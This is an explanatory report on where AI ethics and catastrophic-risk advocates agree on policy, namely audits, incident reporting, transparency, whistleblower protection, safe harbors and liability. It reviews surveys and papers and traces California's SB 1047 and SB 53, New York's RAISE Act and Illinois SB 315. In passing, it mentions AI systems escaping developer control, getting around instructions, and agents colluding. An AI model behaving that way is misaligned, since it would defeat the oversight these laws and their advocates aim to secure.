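# Policy measures backed by both AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates

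## Who are the two camps, and which measures do both support?

Two loose groups of researchers and campaigners want governments to regulate artificial intelligence, but they disagree about what makes it dangerous. AI ethics advocates concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labor abuses and harm to consumers. Catastrophic-risk advocates, often called the AI safety camp, concentrate on mass-casualty misuse of AI, loss of human control over it, and human extinction. Members of the two groups have criticized each other for years but have endorsed the same six measures: a safe harbor for independent researchers, whistleblower protection, mandatory transparency, incident reporting, third-party audits and developer liability. Most of the bills and joint letters on these measures come from the United States.

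### What each camp fears

An essay for Scientific American sums up the ethics camp's position that the real threat of AI lies in wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers, rather than in human extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the camp to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their technologies. The camp's researchers publish at academic conferences such as FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and through institutes such as Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* calls for rules that rest on people's rights and hold companies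 to account now, starting from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House published in 2022.

The catastrophic-risk camp starts from what its members call the control problem: human aims are so complicated that nobody knows how to specify them fully to a machine, and a very capable machine with slightly wrong aims could do enormous damage. Bristow and colleagues trace the camp to mid-twentieth-century control theory and, more recently, to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources, and longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. Members do much of their debating on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, as well as in technical papers. The camp's best-known text is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis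 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026).

### The quarrel

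In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a catastrophic-risk nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The researchers behind a well-known critique of language models replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. That spring Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned of more distant dangers. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher whom Google had forced out, called it a privilege to jump past discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography to "something farther off", in remarks Fortune (2023) published.

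Mitchell's complaint is that extinction talk is a distraction. Bristow and colleagues go further, describing how it can serve the companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investors and recruits, and drawing regulators away from copyright, surveillance and pay. Gebru was still making this argument in October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called the extinction claims overblown and described what is happening as regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to bind it. On this account, the companies lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. People well outside the ethics camp also make the milder charge of distraction. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the Wharton School, complained that doomsday hype was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats,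 as reported by Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

Catastrophic-risk advocates reply that present harms, however real, are small compared with the death of everyone. Some liken focusing only on algorithmic bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Advocates also say that their critics dismiss the danger without arguing against it. Bristow and colleagues list examples of dismissive language, including "fearmongering", "fetish" and comparisons to religion.

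Behind the insults, the camps disagree on substance, most of all about probability. Catastrophic-risk advocates generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that people cannot control at all. Ethics advocates put the chance of this in the foreseeable future near zero. Someone who accepts even a modest probability of extinction will think it outweighs most other items on the agenda, while someone who thinks it negligible will see money and attention going to a fantasy. The camps also weigh harms differently. Catastrophic-risk advocates lean toward protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics advocates toward protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. They also differ over how free AI developers are to behave better, which matters for any rule about who should pay. In the stereotype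 that Bristow and colleagues describe and warn against, ethics advocates hold developers responsible for what they build, while catastrophic-risk advocates see companies as partly trapped by competition and geopolitics.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They studied 10,800 people and found that concern about bias, misinformation and job loss held up even after participants saw apocalyptic warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats the finding as decisive and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the ethics camp's complaint is largely about where grants, recruits and officials' attention go, which a study of public concern can't show.

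Many people share the concerns of both camps or fit neither. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had spoken for years about near-term effects such as job losses and is now a leading voice on catastrophic risk. A working group on AI policy at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members come from different sectors and disciplines, agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, cited that view after sharing a statement against AI harms signed by Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Computer security experts form a separate group. In September 2026 they argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic, according to Hall (2026), in *AI insiders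 fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Bristow and colleagues also list open-source developers, libertarians, investors and people outside the rich countries, and they note that the political left and right each include both believers in uncontrollable AI and skeptics.

### The six measures

Two of the measures protect people who report problems. Under a researcher safe harbor, a company promises, or is required, not to sue outside testers who act in good faith or close their accounts. Many software companies already make such promises to security researchers who find and report security flaws in their products. (A liability safe harbor instead shields a developer from lawsuits if the developer meets a set standard.) Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing or silencing workers who disclose dangers or wrongdoing. American law already protects employees of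 listed companies who report fraud against shareholders.

Mandatory transparency requires developers to disclose facts about their systems, such as what training data they used, what their test results were and how they manage risk. Publicly traded companies have long had to disclose their accounts in a similar way. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may have to publish a safety framework in which they explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them.

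Incident reporting requires or allows people to tell an authority or the public about harms and near misses. The usual model is aviation, where pilots report near-collisions as well as crashes so that investigators can find a fault before it kills anyone. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer examines a system or a company against stated criteria, as an accounting firm examines a company's books. The criteria distinguish an audit from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

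Developer liability lets people harmed by an AI system recover damages from the company that built it, much as an injured driver can sue a carmaker over faulty brakes. Under a negligence standard, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires only that the company caused the harm.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

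People can support any of these measures without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction. Both camps need a public register of AI incidents, for example. A civil-rights lawyer would search it for wrongful arrests that followed a mistaken face match, while someone afraid of losing control over AI would search it for systems that got around their instructions.

Constitutional lawyers use the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people settle on a rule and leave open the theory behind it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the two AI camps, which they call near-term and long-term, make such agreements. The camps must share a practical problem that needs urgent action, and their underlying disagreement must be intractable, either because no answer is in sight or because they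 lack the time to reason it through.

The two camps set aside several disagreements without giving up their views on them. They differ on how much uncertainty is tolerable before a government acts, and on the evidence, including whether the failures of present systems are small-scale previews of what more advanced ones will do. They also differ on whether today's problems will have lasting consequences and whether a policy written now can still be useful once the technology has changed.

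Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue for the benefits of unity. A public feud between two nanotechnologists in 2003 turned their field into a caricature and, they argue, weakened its political influence. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. The third case is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. These cases are suggestive, but three are too few to show that unity made the difference. The policy areas that Stix and Maas suggested for AI were also broader than the six measures: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from manipulation by opaque systems.

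They concede that an agreement that skips the reasons is a stopgap and may be brittle. Nobody has worked out its limits, so it can break without warning when the technology or its effects change. Two camps that rush to agree on one policy may also cut off the conversation that would have led both to a better one. The judgment that the matter is urgent and the dispute intractable is also open to challenge. Their last worry is that a sloppy agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a specific policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They call that the worst of both worlds, since the parties stop debating their principles and get no policy in exchange. "Transparency" and "accountability" are just as vague until someone writes down who must disclose what.

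### Arnold and Toner's list

Three years later, Arnold and Toner (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, addressed policy more directly. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, they argued that "doomers" and "ethicists" were making way for industry lobbyists by fighting each other, and they offered six items that each camp could support on its own terms.

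| Item | What Arnold and Toner propose | The reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector capacity | Better government pay, properly funded agencies, faster federal hiring | For both camps: without knowledge and resources, regulators cannot keep up with the technology, and industry can manipulate them |
| Measurement science | More investment in reproducible tests of AI systems | For both camps: current metrics follow no standard, and marketing teams can cherry-pick them |
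| Third-party audits | Certification of at least some AI systems that federal agencies buy; a public board to oversee the auditors, as in accounting | For both camps: companies should not grade their own homework |
| Incident tracking | A public system with government money and investigatory powers | For ethics advocates: it reveals present harms to act on. For catastrophic-risk advocates: it reveals how more powerful systems might fail |
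| Disclosure | Duties to disclose training data, internal test results and risk management, for AI that affects people's rights or safety | The same pair of reasons, and for both camps: companies know far more about their systems than policymakers do |
| Liability | A government-led process to define who is liable, building on experience in cybersecurity | For both camps: if nobody is accountable, nobody has a strong incentive to make the technology safe |

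Only incident tracking and disclosure come with a separate reason for each camp. Each of the other measures has a single reason that both camps can accept because it doesn't name a specific harm. For example, regulators who understand AI are useful whatever one fears from it. Such general reasons can leave disagreements unresolved. On liability, Arnold and Toner report that both camps agree "in broad strokes" that developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI should pay for the damage, but the camps' whole dispute could remain in deciding which risks and harms are unreasonable.

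Arnold and Toner's list covers audits, incidents, disclosure and liability, as the six measures do. It leaves out whistleblower protection and the researcher safe harbor, and it adds two items that would require more of government than of developers. The list is modest evidence that the two camps agree. Arnold and Toner based it on their own research and on conversations with advocates, and they wrote that the policies could "potentially" appeal to both sides.

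### How to tell a deep agreement from a shallow one

The weaknesses that Stix and Maas admitted suggest what to ask of each measure. There are four questions.

1. Do both camps endorse the measure? Signatures, testimony and published positions can answer this, and a yes is cheap.
2. Would they accept the same legal text? Two groups can both favor incident reporting and still reject each other's definition of an incident.
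3. Which harms must it cover? If a law counts only events that kill many people or cause enormous financial losses, a wrongful arrest will never qualify. If it counts every biased decision, catastrophic-risk advocates may fear that the warning they care about will drown in the pile.
4. What would each camp give up to get it? Suppose Congress offered strict testing of frontier models in return for preemption, the power of a federal law to cancel state laws on the same subject. A group that fears extinction above all might take the deal. A group that relies on state laws against discrimination by algorithms would be paying for someone else's priority with its own.

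## What evidence is there that the two camps agree?

Nobody appears to have surveyed both camps on whether they support the six measures. The evidence for agreement comes from research papers, a joint essay, signatures on letters, and surveys that reached mostly one side or covered other questions. Some of this is good evidence, though often for a slightly different claim.

### What the two fields study

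In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started from 383 papers in an earlier collection and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They left out blog posts, including the debate on LessWrong.

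The two researchers then drew up a list of risks and a list of remedies for each field, AI ethics and AI safety. One of them read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and labeled each paper with up to three risks and three remedies. That researcher did this twice, first with labels from the paper's own field and then with labels from both. A paper counts as overlap if it fits a label from the other field.

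Seven kinds of risk appeared in both fields. Researchers on both sides worry that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their outputs, that benchmarks are unreliable and results hard to reproduce, that developers hide where their data came from, and that governance is weak. Both are also concerned with malicious use, badly specified systems, and how systems behave on data unlike their training data. Their reasons differ, much as Arnold and Toner's did for incident tracking. Ethics researchers want explanations so that someone can be held to account after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. On governance, ethics researchers tend to focus on liability, and safety researchers on whether a system stays reliable over its whole life.

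Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field or the other. Ethics researchers study software that manages workers, people who cannot appeal an automated decision, data collection without consent, and climate damage that harms some people more than others. Safety researchers study systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal, the score it learns from. Ethics researchers also often design remedies together with the people affected, which safety researchers hardly ever do.

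Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published how often they used each label, so one can look up the six measures.

| Measure | Closest label in the ethics papers, and uses | Closest label in the safety papers, and uses |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | External and internal audits: 153 | Risk assessments and audits: 150 |
| Mandatory transparency | Documentation and standardization requirements: 167 | Model provenance and audit trails: 39 |
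| Developer liability | Redress and liability: 72 | None |
| Incident reporting | Adverse event reporting: 16 | Post-deployment monitoring: 50 |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None |
| Researcher safe harbor | None | None |

Only audits have had much attention from both fields, and even there the safety label also covers risk assessments of any kind. A missing label doesn't prove that nobody wrote about the subject, since the two authors may not have thought to list it. Still, readers won't find the whole shared agenda in the research literature.

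The papers also represent the two camps only loosely. The most common risk label among the safety papers, with 282 uses, is "suboptimal modeling choices", an engineering concern. Many of these papers are about making machine learning more robust, and researchers who work on that may have no view on human extinction or on what Congress should do about it. The ethics conferences don't include many of the lawyers and campaigners who do that camp's political work.

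The abstracts have grown more alike over the years, mostly because the safety papers have moved toward the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making everyone's prose similar. Sharing a research problem also doesn't mean supporting the same policy, since two people can agree that benchmarks are unreliable while one wants a federal testing agency and the other wants better benchmarks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't claim that it does. They set aside goals that might be incompatible, and they concede that they may undervalue confrontation where a compromise would weaken regulation.

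### Who works with whom

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately, even though their subjects overlap. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then filtered the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They found that 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

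They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. It was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if two groups of about equal size chose co-authors at random.

That number needs a caveat. By Roytburg and Miller's own classification, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed. Yet the overall 83.1% follows exactly from the separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) if the network holds only two groups. It seems that they either left the mixed half out of this calculation or sorted each mixed author into a camp. Specialists do keep to themselves, then, but about half of the people who publish repeatedly in this area are not specialists in that sense. (Nor are they all bridge-builders, because a single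 stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed.)

A second result is weaker evidence than Roytburg and Miller suggest that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors, but the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths when the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled over the same network. Any network with a few very prolific co-authors will show this pattern. Their result on distance is stronger. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so the gap is real but fairly modest.

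None of this measures agreement, because whether people write papers together doesn't determine whether they support the same bill. But the separation between the fields makes it likely that each has developed its own idea of an audit or an incident without consulting the other.

### An essay by opponents

In November 2025, two groups of writers who had been arguing in public published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* through the magazine Asterisk. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then transforms the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had replied to that way of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

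The essay came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown center that Arnold and Toner came from. Larsen, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it stated their views.

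Point 8 of the eleven covers four of the six measures. The writers want to require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures. They also want regular independent audits of systems during training and at the end, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbors for independent researchers. They call on developers to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. The word "required" appears only in the sentence about transparency, so it is unclear whether the audits would be a legal duty or good practice.

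Incident reporting comes up indirectly, in Point 11, which is about the danger of a company speeding up its AI research in secret. The writers ask that information about safety incidents reach the public quickly, but they don't define an incident or propose an authority to receive the information. The essay doesn't mention liability. That could reflect a disagreement, or the subject may never have come up.

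The essay is better evidence of agreement on wording than anything in the research literature, because people who disagree sharply about the future reviewed the same sentences and kept them. But it is much less clear that either side represented the ethics camp.

Narayanan and Kapoor can represent the ethics camp to some extent. Their earlier project, AI Snake Oil, dealt with the present-day effects of AI, and they hold that risks arise when someone deploys a system rather than when someone develops it, which is close to ethics advocates' view. They also regard superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. But in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, they describe a deliberate shift from present-day impacts toward the medium-term future.

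Their dispute with *AI 2027* is about how fast the world will change and how hard it will be to keep control of AI. The ethics camp also disputes whose injuries should come first, but the essay doesn't address that question or discuss discrimination, surveillance or wage theft. Point 10 says that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and many ethics advocates would probably object to that. So the essay is strong evidence that support for these measures can survive a huge disagreement over forecasts, but it offers very little evidence on whether that support can survive a disagreement over which harms a law must cover.

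Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs, but they expect even the relatively "easy" measures that different sides accept to be a huge challenge in practice.

### What surveys have asked

The survey that comes closest to the six measures is old and one-sided. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 51 of the 92 experts invited in April and May 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) About half of the respondents worked at companies trying to build such systems, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks or nonprofits. They rated 50 statements about what those companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

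In the survey, 98% of respondents supported third-party audits of models, and the mean score of 1.8 was near the top of the scale. Reporting safety incidents scored 1.7. Giving independent researchers access to deployed models, a measure related to the researcher safe harbor, scored lower, at 1.2.

However, these respondents agreed with nearly everything. The average statement had the support of 85.2% of them, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording helped. Support was weaker when a statement involved the government. A proposal that companies notify a state body before deploying a powerful system scored 0.9 overall, with 0.5 among company staff and 1.5 among academics, although the sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection of respondents leaned strongly toward people with a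 record in AGI safety and governance. The 98% is therefore evidence that people in and around the catastrophic-risk camp agreed almost unanimously, three and a half years ago, on what a responsible company would do, but not that they wanted a law requiring it.

A much larger survey covered the concerns of both camps but not policy measures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their ratings. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For nearly all of them, the experts held the developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, and they assigned about the same level of responsibility to governments,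 regulators and standards bodies.

The shared agenda would put legal duties on developers, which makes sense only if developers are the right people to bear them. The experts evidently thought they were, for present harms as well as for catastrophes. They agreed much less about what to worry about. When each named three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%.

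Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much difference "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks would make, and the experts expected all 24 risks to become less severe. But the question didn't define those efforts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policy packages. The experts' agreement that such efforts would help therefore doesn't show that they agree on specific policies.

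*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a survey of 93 people and interviews with 17. Anyone who described their own work as relevant to AI safety and ethics could take part, which opened it to both camps, but the questions were about research methods. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what 111 AI experts said about their beliefs on risk and which arguments moved them. Other recent surveys polled foreign policy experts (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, for the Council on Foreign Relations) and national security professionals (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026).

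### What signatures can add

Coalition letters to Congress have an advantage over the evidence above because people sign them publicly to support an actual policy, sometimes a particular bill. Officials also read such letters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter from AI company employees and researchers when discussing how to protect whistleblowers.

A signed letter doesn't show how many people declined to sign or why, or whether a signatory strongly supports the measure or was doing a friend a favor. A survey with a decent response rate can capture the people who would have declined, provided it asks about something specific. A joint essay can show that particular opponents accept particular wording, but five or six people can't speak for two movements. Research papers are useful in a more limited way, for finding out whether anyone in a field has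 defined what an audit or an incident would be.

The missing survey would not be hard to design. It could invite the people whose work appears in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's two collections, but it would also have to include campaigners. The questions would have to quote real bills and ask respondents which harms each bill should cover and what they would give up to get it passed.

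## Which of the shared measures have become law, and what was cut on the way?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. Together they include four of the six shared measures: mandatory transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party audits. None creates a researcher safe harbor or gives injured people a new right to sue a developer. All three laws are limited to catastrophic risk, and much of their wording comes from California, where the governor vetoed a far stricter bill in 2024.

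### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the 2024 bill SB 1047 to cover models that took at least 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures against "critical harm". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill also included a yearly outside audit, public access to redacted records, protection for whistleblowers, and a new state board to write regulations.

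If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that bring it to a legislator. This bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 extinction statement. Hinton, Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt academic research and open-source development.

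Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected, as an ethics advocate might have, that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules better grounded in evidence.

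### The working group's advice

Newsom then asked Li to lead a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Because Li had opposed SB 1047, the group was unlikely to revive that bill, but the technology industry would also find its advice harder to dismiss.

The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and it pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. It favored mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also backed independent evaluation and suggested that whistleblower laws might cover more than lawbreaking, because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking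 any law.

The group gave two pieces of advice about which AI systems to regulate, and both had lasting consequences. It cautioned against singling out companies by size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. It also told lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. That test favors catastrophic risks over discrimination, because employers could discriminate by algorithm long before frontier models existed, whereas few people without expert training could have designed a new pathogen.

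### Who stood behind SB 53

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, had two of the same sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The third was the Secure AI Project, a catastrophic-risk group (California Legislature, 2025). Encode is unusual in belonging to both camps. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to fight a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, and it later became a prominent advocate on catastrophic risk.

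The committee published lists of supporters in July and September 2025. By September there were 56 entries, including three versions of Encode's name. The entries fall roughly into the following groups.

- **Catastrophic-risk advocates:** the Future of Life Institute, the Existential Risk Observatory, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Redwood Research, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.
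- **Groups concerned with present harms:** the service workers' union SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy and TechEquity Action. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and other children's groups also belong here, though few of them would call themselves AI ethicists.
- **Neither:** Anthropic, the University of California and a handful of start-ups.

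Sixteen of the entries were new since July, and most of the newcomers work on children, privacy or labor. So the coalition broadened over the summer, mainly on the present-harms side. But DAIR and Data & Society, two of the ethics camp's research institutes, are not on the list. Unions and campaigners represented the ethics camp in Sacramento, and their support doesn't show what the camp's researchers thought of the bill.

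All the listed opponents were business or technology associations. Some, including the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, said they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended the bill.

### What the law covers

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The Senate had approved an early version 37–0 and the final one 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026.

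It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. Both kinds must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not punish certain employees who warn of danger.

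Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
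- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A hiring system that turned away 100,000 qualified applicants would not meet this definition. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations would not meet it either, because the law counts casualties per incident.

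SB 53 does not resolve the objections in Newsom's veto message, because it still selects models by size, regardless of how people use them. It also selects companies by revenue, against the working group's advice, as the business groups pointed out. The legislature responded by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The committee expected these updates to matter because more efficient training may let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power.

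### What changed over the summer

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened SB 53 by adding yearly independent audits and a 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities of imminent danger. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The deadline stayed in the bill, but amendments of September 5 removed the audits and much else.

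| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
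| Deaths or injuries that make a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if it results in death or injury |

Of the changes in the table, only the one to the casualty threshold broadened the law, and another edit partly offset it. The July text counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, but the enacted text counts only harm from a single incident.

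The law still requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and to disclose how far those evaluators were involved. The text would allow a company to report that it used none. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework now faces a fine, but the law does not require an independent audit to check for breaches.

The committee acknowledged that the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns, and several changes closely match requests in the business groups' July letter. The groups had asked the legislature not to treat contractors as employees, to accept existing model documentation in place of a new transparency report, and to keep the attorney general from redefining which developers the law covers. They got all three changes but not a 60-day grace period for fixing violations, and they kept opposing the bill.

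Wiener's bill was already limited to catastrophes before the September cuts. Those cuts weakened protections that both camps wanted, such as audits and cover for contractors, so neither camp gained at the other's expense. Arnold and Toner had described roughly this danger, with industry lobbyists as the winners, except that here the camps were working together.

The list of supporters also does not reliably show who backed the final text. The amendments appeared in print only late in the week before the September hearing, and the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to revise their positions. Some may have been listed as supporters because they endorsed an earlier version, before the audits were removed.

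Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the list, wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. A skeptic could take this as proof that the law changes little. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. That is a reasonable argument for a legal minimum, but it's hard to check because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without one.

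### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states soon used it as one. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

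The rewrite, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. An earlier print of the bill had protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. The final act has no whistleblower section, so workers must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

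The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting and publication rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

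Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that it contains the country's first requirement for annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also combines New York's 72-hour deadline and fines with California's protection for employees who handle safety risks. It does not restore protection for contractors, and it keeps summaries of internal-use risks confidential.

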